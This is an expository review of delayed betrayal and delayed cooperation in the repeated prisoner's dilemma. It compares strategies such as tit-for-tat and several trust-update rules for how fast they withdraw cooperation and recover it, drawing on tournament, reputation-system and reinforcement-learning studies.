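# Delayed betrayal and delayed cooperation in repeated games: can learning agents be exploited, and can cooperation recover?

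## What does it mean to exploit a cooperative learner, or for cooperation to recover?

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Game theorists, biologists and computer scientists use its repeated form to study how cooperation can last when nobody enforces it. Repetition matters because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. However, an agent that adjusts to its partner can fail in two ways. The partner may exploit it by cooperating until the agent cooperates reliably and then defecting. Or the partner may defect at first and later switch to cooperating while the agent keeps defecting, so that cooperation never recovers. An agent that quickly gives up on partners limits its losses in the first case but delays recovery in the second, so evidence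 about how it handles one kind of switch is of little use without evidence about the other.

### The game and its length

In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time. In the version made familiar by Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. A player does better by defecting whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). If both defect for this reason, they get 1 each when they could have had 3. The definition of the game also requires that mutual cooperation beat taking turns exploiting each other, which here averages 2.5 per round.

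A player who defects in every round gets at least 1 per round against any opponent. No strategy can guarantee more, because the opponent may defect every time. This guaranteed average is the security level.

The effect of repetition depends on what the players know about when the game will end. If they know the number of rounds, both defect in the last one because there are no later rounds to influence. Their choices in the second-to-last round then can't change what happens in the last, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that people mostly ignore this logic until the final few rounds. If another round follows each one with probability *w*, no round is certain to be the last. Against a partner who would respond to one defection by defecting forever, cooperating throughout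 has an expected payoff of 3/(1 − *w*), and defecting throughout has an expected payoff of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), so cooperating is better when *w* exceeds one half.

An organiser can also fix the length of the game and hide it. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports on Axelrod's second computer tournament, to which 62 contestants submitted programs for the repeated game. The announced rules gave the game a 0.00346 chance of ending after each move. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving code and reran it for *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. They point out that Axelrod had drawn five lengths beforehand and used the same five for every pair. His report lists four of them, 63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds, and they infer that the fifth was 156. Hiding the length matters for any study of betrayal, because a defection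 just before a known end can be explained without exploited trust.

### The named strategies

A strategy is a rule that gives a move for every possible history of play. Six of them serve as landmarks in this field.

- Always cooperate plays the cooperative move in every round.
- Always defect plays the other one in every round.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move.
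- Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, and defects in every round after that.
- Generous tit-for-tat plays like tit-for-tat but answers a fixed fraction of defections with cooperation.
- Win-stay lose-shift cooperates first, and afterwards cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects if they made different ones.

The last rule is named for what it does, which is to repeat a move that scored 5 or 3 and change one that scored 1 or 0. The fraction in generous tit-for-tat depends on the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives 25% for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. This appears to be a mistake, because the formula in the same entry, the smaller of 1 − (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) and (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), gives one third.

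### Two opponents that switch

A delayed defector cooperates for an initial phase and then defects. A delayed cooperator does the reverse. Both are scripted opponents, whose moves are fixed in advance regardless of what the agent does. The switch round is the first round of the new behaviour. Suppose tit-for-tat plays ten rounds against each of them, with round six as the switch round.

| | Round 1 | Rounds 2–5 | Round 6 | Rounds 7–10 | Total |
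|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed defector's move | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect | |
| Tit-for-tat's move | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | defect | |
| Tit-for-tat's payoff | 3 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| Opponent's payoff | 3 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 24 |
| Delayed cooperator's move | defect | defect | cooperate | cooperate | |
| Tit-for-tat's move | cooperate | defect | defect | cooperate | |
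| Tit-for-tat's payoff | 0 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 21 |
| Opponent's payoff | 5 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 21 |

The delayed defector finishes five points ahead, a lead it gains entirely in round six. The delayed cooperator gains a five-point lead in round one and loses it in round six.

### Reacting and learning

Tit-for-tat changed its move within both games, but it did not adapt, because its rule stayed the same. The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* describes such rules with two numbers, the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and the probability of cooperating after the other player defected. For tit-for-tat these are 1 and 0 in every round, so it answers a defection with a defection whether five or five hundred cooperative rounds came before.

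A learner revises its rule for choosing actions during play, so the length of the good or bad phase can matter a great deal. In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) work through the old example of fictitious play, in which a learner chooses the best reply to the frequencies of its partner's past actions. In a game where both players want to choose the same action, a partner who has played one action for *n* rounds must play the other for *n* + 1 rounds before the learner switches to it.

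The line between learners and fixed policies is less sharp than it sounds. Loftin and Oliehoek treat a learning algorithm as one more strategy, a function from histories to moves, which is formally correct. Some fixed programs also have a long memory. Champion, named after its author, came second in Axelrod's second tournament. It cooperated for ten moves and played tit-for-tat for the next fifteen. After that, as Knight and colleagues describe it, it defected only if the opponent had just defected, had cooperated in under 60% of all rounds so far, and also lost a random draw. Against an opponent that cooperated for sixty rounds and then began defecting, Champion could not retaliate until it had faced 41 defections. How heavily a rule weighs the distant past may therefore matter more for delayed betrayal than whether the rule is called learning. In what follows, "learner" means an agent whose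 policy changes during play, and "fixed policy" means a rule like tit-for-tat.

### Four measures

The betrayal lag is the number of defections an agent suffers after the switch before it stops cooperating. The recovery lag is the number of cooperative moves a reformed opponent must make before the agent cooperates again. Both equal 1 for tit-for-tat. Of the other two measures, one compares the agent's payoff with its security level, and the other compares it with the payoff attainable with that particular partner.

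The comparison with the security level depends on which rounds are included. Tit-for-tat averaged 1.9 per round against the delayed defector, well above the security level of 1, but it got only 4 points from the five rounds after the switch, an average of 0.8. A long cooperative phase can hide poor results later in the game when all rounds are averaged together. An agent that always cooperates never defends itself, yet it averages 2.4 per round against an opponent that cooperates for 400 rounds and then defects for 100.

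Here are all six strategies in the same two ten-round games. The entries for generous tit-for-tat are expected values, assuming it forgives a defection with probability one third.

| Strategy | Payoff against delayed defector | Payoff against delayed cooperator | Betrayal lag | Recovery lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 30 | 30 | 0 | never recovers |
| Grim trigger | 19 | 29 | 1 | never recovers |
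| Tit-for-tat | 19 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 17.7 | 19 | 1.5 in a long game | 0 or 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 17 | 27 | 1, then relapses | never recovers |
| Always cooperate | 15 | 15 | never stops | 0 |

After the betrayal, win-stay lose-shift defects, gets 1 point, treats that as a failure and goes back to cooperating, so the defector earns 5 points every other round. Whether it ends up cooperating with the delayed cooperator depends on how many times that opponent defects at the start. After five opening defections, win-stay lose-shift defects in round six, earns 5 points and keeps defecting for good. It would have cooperated as soon as the opponent did if there had been only four.

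### Why a high score against a script proves little

Always defect has the highest payoff in both columns, and it would for any number of rounds. If a scripted opponent cooperates in *k* of *n* rounds, an agent that always defects scores 5*k* + (*n* − *k*). Each time the agent cooperates instead, it loses 2 points if the opponent cooperates in that round and 1 point if the opponent defects, and it gains nothing later because the script doesn't respond to its moves. Unconditional defection is therefore the best reply to every opponent that ignores history, whatever the order of the opponent's moves.

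An agent therefore scores lower for the behaviour that a test of recovery is meant to find. Against the delayed cooperator, tit-for-tat scores 8 points less than grim trigger because it returns to cooperation in rounds seven to ten, while grim trigger keeps defecting. This problem applies to *In Trust We Survive* (Chen, Barbero and colleagues, 2026), which tested a learner with a trust variable against opponents that included both delayed strategies and scored it by average payoff. The lags separate an agent that resumed cooperation from one that went on taking 5s, but they can also mislead if used alone, since always defect has a perfect betrayal lag.

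### When the partner responds

A partner can also start by defecting and later become a reciprocator, a player that answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. In this example, it defects for five rounds, cooperates in the sixth as a peace offering, and from the seventh copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always defects gets 5 points in round six and 1 in every other round, for a total of 14 over ten rounds. An agent that defects for the first five rounds and then cooperates gets 20. Over a hundred rounds the totals are 104 and 290.

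Tit-for-tat defects in round six, copying the partner's move in round five, while the partner cooperates. In round seven tit-for-tat cooperates, but the partner defects in response to round six. The two keep alternating like this for the rest of the game, each averaging 2.5 per round. Tit-for-tat's recovery lag is still 1, as it was against the script, but the two players never again cooperate in the same round. Against a responsive partner, recovery has to mean that mutual cooperation returns and holds, and that depends partly on the agent's own timing.

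The same difference appears in learning theory, which usually measures a learner by its regret, meaning how much more it would have earned with the best fixed action in hindsight if the opponent's moves had stayed the same. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate for a hundred rounds earn 300 each. If one player's hundred cooperative moves are held fixed, the other would have earned 500 by always defecting, so its regret is 200. But a tit-for-tat partner would have stopped cooperating after the first round, and always defecting would have earned only 104. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) use this as their motivating example in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*. When both players keep ordinary regret low in the prisoner's dilemma, their average play converges on mutual defection. Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation, but its regret grows in proportion to the number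 of rounds.

Their remedy, like that of Loftin and Oliehoek, is to compare the learner's payoff with what another strategy would have earned had the partner reacted to it. This is what "attainable" means when the partner responds. Arora, Dinitz and Marinov (2018) show in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that in some settings, any sequence of play that does well by this standard must do badly by the one that holds the partner's actions fixed, and vice versa. They also show that the conflict disappears when the opponent runs a suitable learning algorithm.

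Comparing an agent's payoff with the best it could have attained is a demanding standard, and an agent can fall short even when its learning is not at fault. Defecting is the best first move against always defect, but against grim trigger it makes the partner defect in every later round. Axelrod concluded that when the future matters enough, no strategy is best regardless of the partner's. Loftin and Oliehoek go further and prove that in some games no learning algorithm can match the best fixed choice against every adaptive partner, even when the partner never punishes a move permanently. When an agent falls short, we should therefore check whether it could have known better.

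Responsive exploiters also predate the machine-learning literature. Craig Feathers's entry in Axelrod's second tournament, TRANQUILIZER, usually cooperated for the first dozen or two dozen moves if the other player did, then defected without provocation. Unlike a delayed defector, it adjusted to the other player's response, defecting more often if the other player kept cooperating. As long as its own average stayed at 2.25 or more, it never defected twice in a row or in more than a quarter of the rounds. A player that always cooperated could end up with 2.25 points per round while TRANQUILIZER got 3.5. Since 2.25 is more than twice the security level, checking only whether a player's payoff falls below that level would miss the exploitation.

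TRANQUILIZER finished only 27th with this strategy. According to Axelrod, such programs provoked enough punishment from other programs to leave both sides worse off than if they had simply cooperated. Tit-for-tat, which retaliated immediately after the first probe, won. That result depended partly on luck and on which other programs entered, since tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of 25,000 reruns by Knight and colleagues.

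## How does the rule for updating trust decide the damage from betrayal and the speed of recovery?

Tit-for-tat responds only to its partner's last move, so both its lags are 1. Other agents summarise the whole relationship in a trust variable, which rises when the partner cooperates and falls when it defects. Chen and colleagues' learner has a trust variable with its own update rule, but simpler agents are enough to show the effects of choosing different rules. Suppose an agent cooperates whenever its trust is at least 0.5 and defects otherwise. Its trust ranges from 0 to 1, starts at 0.5, and changes only in response to the partner's moves.

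### Counting every round equally

Suppose trust is the share of past rounds in which the partner cooperated, and the agent cooperates when trust is at least 0.5. After *n* cooperative moves and *k* defections, trust is *n*/(*n* + *k*), which falls below 0.5 only when *k* exceeds *n*. The agent therefore cooperates through *n* + 1 defections, so a delayed defector that cooperates for 100 rounds can then exploit the agent for 101. If the partner instead starts with *n* defections and then cooperates *m* times, trust is *m*/(*n* + *m*), which reaches 0.5 when *m* equals *n*. A delayed cooperator that defected for 100 rounds must therefore cooperate for 100 before the agent cooperates again.

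In the betrayal case, the agent earns 3 points in each of the first 100 rounds and nothing in the next 101, an average of 1.49 per round. Its opponent averages just over 4. The agent is exploited by the standard of mutual cooperation, which would have paid it about twice as much. The security level is 1 point per round, the same as the payoff for mutual defection. The agent's average is above that level over the whole game, so it is not exploited by this standard unless we count only from the switch, after which it earns 0 per round until it withdraws.

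No opponent can hurt the agent much more than that. The agent risks a round only when it has seen at least as many cooperative moves as defections, and each of those cooperative moves earned it 3 points or more. Before the last round in which it gets 0, it has therefore averaged at least 1.5 points a round, and in every later round it gets at least 1. Its total can never fall more than one point below the security level. The agent risks only what it has already gained from its partner, a principle that some strategies for safe risk-taking apply deliberately.

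The long good phase doesn't raise the opponent's average either. An opponent that cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones keeps trust at or above 0.5 forever, so the agent never withdraws. The agent averages 1.5 per round and the opponent 4, about the same as in the delayed betrayal. The delay changes the timing by putting all the damage at the end, when the agent has the longest good record to look back on.

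### Giving recent rounds more weight

An exponential average moves trust a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest observation. With a rate of 0.1, new trust is 0.9 times old trust, plus 0.1 if the partner cooperated. After *k* defections, trust falls from 1 to 0.9 to the power *k*. It is 0.53 after six defections and 0.48 after seven, so the betrayal lag is 7. After *k* cooperative moves, trust rises from 0 to 1 minus 0.9 to the power *k*, so the recovery lag is also 7. Both lags are the same whether the first phase lasted a hundred rounds or ten thousand.

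The agent can also use one rate after defections and another after cooperation. For either rate, the lag is the smallest number of rounds n for which (1 − rate)^n is one half or below. With a rate of 0.2 after defections and 0.02 after cooperation, the agent stops cooperating after 4 defections but needs 35 cooperative moves to start again.

| How the agent updates trust | Betrayal lag | Recovery lag |
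|---|---|---|
| Running average, first phase of *n* rounds | *n* + 1 | *n* |
| Exponential average, rate 0.01 | 69 | 69 |
| Exponential average, rate 0.1 | 7 | 7 |
| Exponential average, 0.2 down and 0.02 up | 4 | 35 |

The exponential entries assume that trust starts at exactly 1 or 0.

These lags also affect what a self-interested partner chooses to do. Compared with mutual cooperation, each unpunished defection earns the partner 2 more points, and each later round of mutual defection earns it 2 fewer. With a betrayal lag of *L*, a single lasting betrayal raises the partner's total score only if it begins fewer than 2*L* rounds before the end of the game. This threshold is 8 rounds for an agent with a lag of 4, 14 for an agent with a lag of 7, and 202 for the running-average agent after a hundred good rounds.

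A similar calculation applies to reform. A partner stuck in mutual defection loses 1 point in each round in which it cooperates and the agent still defects, and gains 2 points per round once cooperation returns. Reform is worthwhile only if the number of rounds left is more than 1.5 times the recovery lag. The agent that updates at a rate of 0.1 is worth winning back with 11 rounds left. The agent that needs 35 cooperative moves is worth winning back only if at least 53 rounds remain, so a sensible partner may not try, even though both would gain from cooperating.

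### Beta counts and forgetting

Many trust systems in computer science count a partner's good acts (*c*) and bad acts (*d*), and calculate trust as (*c* + 1)/(*c* + *d* + 2). This is the mean of a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate of good behaviour is given the counts. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) used it for online trading. The added 1 and 2 make trust start at one half and keep early estimates moderate. They don't affect the lags here, because trust is 0.5 or more exactly when *c* is at least *d*. The agent therefore behaves the same as one that uses a running average.

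ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that the Beta model assumes each partner has a fixed probability of behaving well. This assumption makes the model slow to react. If it were true, a hundred good interactions would be strong evidence about the next one, and a few defections would look like bad luck. A delayed defector violates the assumption in the round when it switches to defection.

A common remedy is to give old evidence less weight. In each round, the agent multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor before adding the new observation. With a factor of 0.9, the sum of the counts never exceeds 10, however long the game lasts. The agent's trust then crosses 0.5 in exactly the same rounds as an exponential average that starts at 0.5 and has a rate of 0.1. Its betrayal lag is 4 after five good rounds and 7 after 21 or more.

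Forgetting protects the agent from an opponent that builds up trust before defecting, but it also lets an opponent with a terrible record regain trust after little cooperation. Two scripted opponents alternate between cooperating and defecting. One cooperates for 20 rounds and defects for 20, and the other cooperates for 20 and defects for 40. Once the cycles have settled, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

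| Opponent's cycle | Agent's memory | Agent | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 good, 20 bad | Running average | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| 20 good, 20 bad | Forgetting factor 0.9 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| 20 good, 40 bad | Running average | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 20 good, 40 bad | Forgetting factor 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.72 |

When the good and bad phases are equally long, the running-average agent never stops cooperating, because the opponent's good moves always equal or outnumber its bad ones. The forgetful agent stops six rounds into each bad phase. When the bad phases are twice as long as the good ones, the running-average agent soon stops cooperating for good and earns 5 points each time the opponent cooperates. The forgetful agent resumes cooperating after seven good moves in each cycle and then suffers six more defections. The opponent would have earned 1 point per round by always defecting against an agent that had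 given up on it. It earns about 70% more than that by alternating phases against the forgetful agent, but would have earned less than that by doing so against the running-average agent.

### Repairing trust in order to spend it

In networks where devices must decide which others to rely on, security researchers call behaviour that alternates between good and bad to keep a usable trust rating an on-off attack. Sun, Han and colleagues (2006), in *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks*, identified attacks on the trust calculation itself and developed defences for ad hoc networks. Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015), in *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, explain why on-off attacks are hard to rule out. Devices sometimes fail by accident, so a trust system needs a way for them to regain trust, and an attacker can pass off its bad acts as temporary errors. Chae and colleagues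 argue that existing schemes for restoring trust failed to distinguish attacks from accidental errors, and they tested a replacement in a simulated wireless sensor network.

An opponent can keep exploiting the agent with a rate of 0.1 by repairing trust before it collapses. The opponent defects whenever trust would still be at least 0.5 afterwards, and cooperates otherwise. This settles into a cycle of eleven rounds with five defections. The agent cooperates in every round, averaging 1.64 while the opponent averages 3.91. The agent's betrayal lag of 7 limits the damage from one lasting betrayal, but it doesn't help here because trust never falls low enough for the agent to stop cooperating.

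Separate rates for losing and regaining trust help much more here. When the agent loses trust at 0.2 and regains it at 0.02, the same opponent must cooperate 14 or 15 times to make up for each defection. The opponent averages about 3.13, hardly more than the 3 it would get by cooperating honestly, and the agent gets about 2.81.

Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models with The Introduction of Con-man Agents*, proved results of this kind for several published trust models. Their con man cooperates until the victim's trust reaches some threshold, defects once, and repeats. One of the models is by Yu and Singh and runs from −1 to 1. When trust is high, each cooperative move multiplies its distance from 1 by (1 − *α*), and each defection divides that distance by (1 + *β*), where *β* is negative. The number of cooperative moves that cancels one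 defection is therefore

ln(1 + *β*) / ln(1 − *α*).

With *α* at 0.05 and *β* at −0.5, a defection doubles the distance from full trust, and 14 cooperative moves undo it. Salehi-Abari and White show that the formula holds for any positive threshold below 1. Repair also takes as many cooperative moves after the hundredth betrayal as after the first, so a con man who knows the two parameters can keep cheating indefinitely.

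They reach the same conclusion for a reputation system called Regret, which is unrelated to regret in learning theory. Regret gives later ratings more weight, and repairing one defection takes at most (1 + threshold)/(1 − threshold) cooperative moves, which is 3 for a threshold of 0.5 and 19 for 0.9. For another system, FIRE, which uses exponentially fading weights, the number of cooperative moves needed is again the same in every cycle. In the proofs for Regret and FIRE, they assume that trust is exactly at the threshold when the con man defects, a simplification they mark for further study.

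Their own alternative, AER, requires more cooperative moves to restore trust after each betrayal. This number rises without limit, so no fixed cycle can exploit the victim forever. Trust can still recover, but more slowly the more often the partner has defected. However, a partner that often defects by accident would need the same growing number of cooperative moves as a con man.

### Cheating in a market

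Unlike partners in a repeated game, sellers in an online market can often leave and return under another name, and they may know that buyers will take weeks to discover fraud. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, simulated such a market to see whether cheating could be profitable despite the buyers' trust systems. The market had 100 buyers, 250 honest sellers, 250 sellers who cheated at random half the time, and 250 who followed a planned attack. Buyers learned after 14 days whether a sale was honest, and always reported truthfully. An honest seller kept a quarter of the price as profit, while a cheat shipped nothing and kept the full price, so a cheat needed only a quarter of an honest seller's turnover to earn as much.

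The reputation lag attack was the closest to delayed defection. The seller was honest for 45 days, cheated for 15, then abandoned its account and opened another. In a value-imbalance attack, the seller was honest in small sales and cheated in large ones. In a re-entry attack, the seller cheated from a new account for a while and then replaced it, with no honest period.

They tested five trust systems. Tran and Cohen's buyers learned only from their own purchases. The Beta system pooled all the buyers' counts. TRAVOS also used beta counts, but its buyers stopped asking others once they had enough experience of their own. Yu and Singh's system used a different theory of evidence. Basic Trunits required sellers to deposit trust units, with more required for larger sales. The table gives the average cheat's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's.

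| System | Random cheating | Reputation lag | Value imbalance | Re-entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122 | 139 | 146 | 5,573 |
| Beta | 63 | 59 | 126 | 229 |
| TRAVOS | 58 | 74 | 225 | 310 |
| Yu and Singh | 82 | 270 | 200 | 263 |
| Basic Trunits | 0 | 101 | 35 | 292 |

Building a reputation and then cheating was far more profitable than honesty against Yu and Singh's system, but it did slightly worse than cheating at random against the Beta system. The Beta result is surprising because beta counts without forgetting have the longest betrayal lag of any rule above. Kerr and Cohen explain that the attack worked the first time, but by the next round of new accounts the buyers had found honest sellers and preferred them to strangers. Having other partners to choose from protected buyers whose update rule was slow. An agent in a two-player game has no other partners, so the Beta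 system's result doesn't show that the same counts would be safe there.

TRAVOS did worse than the Beta system against all three planned attacks. Kerr and Cohen suggest that its buyers had come to rely on their own experience with a seller, so they missed other buyers' warnings when the seller began to cheat. Each buyer then had to discover the cheating for itself.

The value-imbalance results suggest a weakness that doesn't appear in the standard prisoner's dilemma, where every round has the same stakes. If an agent counts good moves without weighing them by their stakes, a partner can build trust when the stakes are low and then cheat when they are high. Basic Trunits resisted this attack because its deposits grew with the value of the sale, but it was vulnerable to the re-entry attack because it gave new sellers a starting stock of trust units.

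The percentages come from the second half of one 1,000-day run for each system, though Kerr and Cohen report that other runs gave very similar results. Two thirds of the sellers in every run were dishonest in some way. Kerr and Cohen chose the lengths of the honest and dishonest periods arbitrarily, so a low percentage shows only that this version of the attack failed.

### Ceilings after a violation

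Trust can recover slowly because the agent gains it at a low rate, as in the agent with rates of 0.2 and 0.02, or because a violation limits how high it can go afterward. Coopetition-Gym, a set of 20 simulated games for training reinforcement learners, uses both mechanisms. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) describes the trust model as two layers, immediate trust and a slower-moving reputation, with bad news weighted three times as heavily as good news.

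Coopetition-Gym's *TrustDilemma-v0* gives the equations for a two-player game in which each player contributes between 0 and 100. A signal *σ* compares the partner's contribution *a* with a baseline *b*, which the documentation puts at about 35:

*σ* = 1.5 × (*a* − *b*)/*b*

Trust *τ* then changes by

+0.15 × *σ* × (1 − *τ*) if *σ* is positive, or −0.45 × |*σ*| × *τ* if *σ* is negative.

A sufficiently bad signal also adds 0.5 to a damage score *R*, which otherwise shrinks by 2% per round. Trust can't exceed 1 − *R*. Trust also raises the payoffs in this game, so it is part of the environment as well as something a player might use to choose its move.

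The three-to-one ratio holds for signals of equal size. A partner that contributes nothing sends a signal of −1.5 and removes 67.5% of the existing trust, while one that contributes 70 sends +1.5 and closes 22.5% of the gap to full trust. But a partner can exceed the baseline by much more than it can fall short. One that contributes all 100 sends a signal of about 2.8 and closes 42% of the gap, so the ratio for the most extreme moves is only about 1.6 to one.

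If we give our threshold agent this trust variable, a single complete defection lowers its trust from full to 0.325, and it withdraws at once. The damage score is then 0.5, which sets a ceiling of 0.5 on trust. Trust can return to that ceiling in two rounds if the partner contributes 70 per round. A second defection in a row raises the damage score to 0.99 and lowers the ceiling to 0.01. The ceiling then takes 34 rounds to return to 0.5, about a third of a 100-round game, however generously the partner behaves.

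The damage equation in the documentation implies that this ceiling gradually rises, because damage that shrinks by 2% per round halves in about 34 rounds. The documentation nevertheless describes the ceiling as permanent and full recovery as impossible. The difference often matters little in a 100-round game, since trust can't return to 0.9 for 80 rounds after a single violation.

### Trust as checking less often

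So far the agent has seen every move automatically. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) note that checking what a partner did often takes time or money, and they define trust as checking less. Their trusting strategy begins by playing tit-for-tat and checking every round. Once the partner's cooperative moves exceed its defections by a set number, the agent cooperates and checks only occasionally, with probability *p* in each round. If it catches a defection, it goes back to playing tit-for-tat and checking every round for the rest of the game.

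They pair it with an exploiter that cooperates until the agent reaches its trust threshold and then always defects. The exploiter is therefore a delayed defector, and the round in which it switches depends on the agent's rule. Each defection has a chance *p* of being detected, so in a long game the exploiter defects 1/*p* times on average, including the time it is caught. Perret and colleagues used checking rates of 0.25 and 0.04, which give averages of 4 and 25 defections. At the lower rate, about one betrayal in eight would go undetected for fifty rounds.

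Their simulations used games with an average of 50 rounds and a trust threshold of 3. If the game instead lasts exactly 50 rounds, with the standard payoffs and no cost of checking, a trusting agent that checks at a rate of 0.25 averages 1.04 against the exploiter, which averages 1.44. At a checking rate of 0.04, the agent averages about 0.69 and the exploiter about 2.83. The agent's average over the whole game is now below its security level, because it risks far more than it gained in the three good rounds. This couldn't happen with the running average. But even 2.83 is less than the exploiter would have earned by continuing to cooperate. In a game of this length, betraying the agent right after the threshold is better for the exploiter than continuing to cooperate only if the agent checks less than about 3.4% of the time.

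In Perret and colleagues' evolutionary model, players tend to copy strategies that earn more. The trusting strategy remained common even with the exploiter in the population, and at intermediate checking costs it was the most common strategy in the prisoner's dilemma. It avoided the checking cost that tit-for-tat incurs in every round. Lowering the checking rate from 0.25 to 0.04 reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but increased it in two games where defecting is less tempting.

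Skipping checks can also keep an accidental defection from disrupting cooperation. When two tit-for-tat players face each other, one accidental defection sets off a chain of retaliation. An agent that checks a quarter of the time misses three quarters of isolated accidents and continues to cooperate after them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trusting strategy raised cooperation most when players made mistakes in 2% to 3% of their moves.

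This model separates resuming cooperation from going back to checking less, which the threshold agent doesn't do. After catching a defection, the agent plays tit-for-tat, so it cooperates again as soon as its partner does, and its recovery lag is 1. However, it never goes back to checking less. Perret and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest that rebuilding trust could support more cooperation in the long run, but might also attract exploiters. Those exploiters would have to behave well for a long time before each new betrayal, which might make the tactic unprofitable.

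### Accidents, withdrawal and repair

For an agent with a trust threshold, the betrayal lag minus one is the number of defections in a row that it will overlook. If it withdraws after 4 deliberate defections, it also withdraws after 4 accidental ones, so making it respond faster to betrayal also makes it less tolerant of a run of accidents.

An agent's tolerance for scattered accidental defections depends on the ratio of the rate at which it gains trust, *u*, to the rate at which it loses trust, *d*. When trust is near 0.5, a cooperative move raises it by about *u*/2 and a defection lowers it by about *d*/2, so gains and losses balance if the partner defects in a share *u*/(*u* + *d*) of rounds. If accidents are rarer than this, the agent's trust stays above 0.5 on average. A deliberate exploiter can also defect up to about this often without losing the agent's cooperation.

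| Weight of bad news to good | Share of defections tolerated | Agent's payoff at that share | Partner's payoff at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| 3 to 1 | 25% | 2.25 | 3.50 |
| 10 to 1 | 9% | 2.73 | 3.18 |

These are upper limits for the exploiter, because large steps in trust force it to leave a margin. The middle row matches TRANQUILIZER's best case against a player that always cooperates.

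A ratio of ten to one makes exploitation almost pointless, but it also makes the agent stop cooperating with a well-meaning partner that defects by mistake in 10% of rounds. The agent's trust in that partner drifts towards an average of 0.47. If the partner reciprocates, it will defect in response, and the agent may then require 35 cooperative moves in a row from a player that stopped cooperating only because the agent did.

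Raising both rates avoids the long wait. With both at 0.5, one defection takes trust from just under 1 to just under 0.5, one cooperative move raises it from zero to 0.5, and the agent behaves much like tit-for-tat. It responds quickly to changes in its partner's behavior, but a single accidental defection can again disrupt cooperation between two such agents. Fast withdrawal with fast repair therefore sacrifices tolerance of accidents, slow withdrawal with fast repair leaves the agent open to on-off attacks, and fast withdrawal with slow repair shuts out partners who have reformed.

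An agent can ease this trade-off only by using information that a single trust value discards. AER uses the history of earlier betrayals, and Basic Trunits uses the size of the stakes. Chae and colleagues try to distinguish errors from disguised attacks. None of these methods helps in the switch round of a first betrayal, because a delayed defector and an honest partner that has just made a mistake have the same record at that point.

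## What happened when learners with a trust variable met opponents that switch?

The agents in the last section followed a fixed rule for turning trust into moves. Chen and colleagues instead gave the trust variable to a learner, a method they named Emergent Trust Learning (ETL). They reported that it resisted delayed betrayal and recovered from bad starts. Their success measure can't support either claim, but an earlier version of the same experiment shows more of what such a learner did.

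### How Emergent Trust Learning works

ETL attaches to a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The learner observes only its own rewards and immediate surroundings, and it gets no bonus for cooperating. Its short-term memory holds the situation, action and reward for a fixed number of recent steps, and its long-term memory holds them for every step so far. Chen and colleagues intend the short-term memory to detect sudden changes and the long-term memory to preserve what has worked over many episodes.

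Trust, *T*, runs from −1 to 1. After each step it changes by

Δ*T* = *αs* − *βd* + *γ*(*T̄* − *T*),

and it stops at −1 or 1 if the change would carry it further. Support, *s*, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how favourable the latest outcome was. Dissatisfaction, *d*, is zero or more and measures harm, risk or unfairness. *T̄* is a smoothed long-run value of trust, and *α*, *β* and *γ* set the weight of each term.

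Both signals come from the agent's own outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, Chen and colleagues derive them from payoffs but don't explain how. The conversion could matter a good deal, because an agent that defects on a cooperator earns 5, the highest possible payoff, so its own defection might raise its trust. Mutual defection might lower its trust even if the agent started it.

Trust also controls how much the agent explores. When trust has varied a lot recently, the exploration rate *ε* grows by 10% per step, up to 0.9. Otherwise it shrinks by 0.5% per step towards a minimum. The agent takes the cooperative action with probability 1 − *ε* if trust is above 0.5 and the situation looks stable, and with probability *ε* otherwise.

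Taken literally, this rule makes the agent cooperate more with partners it distrusts than with those it trusts once *ε* passes one half. At 0.9, it would cooperate in 10% of rounds with a trusted partner and in 90% with a distrusted one. A betrayal makes trust vary, so *ε* would rise just when the agent needs to withdraw cooperation. Starting from 0.05, *ε* passes one half after 25 unstable steps, and from 0.9 it needs 118 stable steps to fall back below one half. Chen and colleagues may have programmed a more ordinary rule than the one they printed, such as a random move in a share *ε* of rounds.

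### Why a long good record delays the response

The third term of the update pulls trust towards its long-run level, *T̄*. Suppose many good rounds have brought both *T* and *T̄* to 1, and each defection now subtracts 0.1 from *T*. Without the third term, trust falls to 0.5 after five defections, and the agent stops cooperating. With *γ* at 0.1, the pull starts at zero and grows as trust falls below *T̄*. If *T̄* stays close to 1, trust is still 0.59 after five defections, and the agent stops cooperating after seven.

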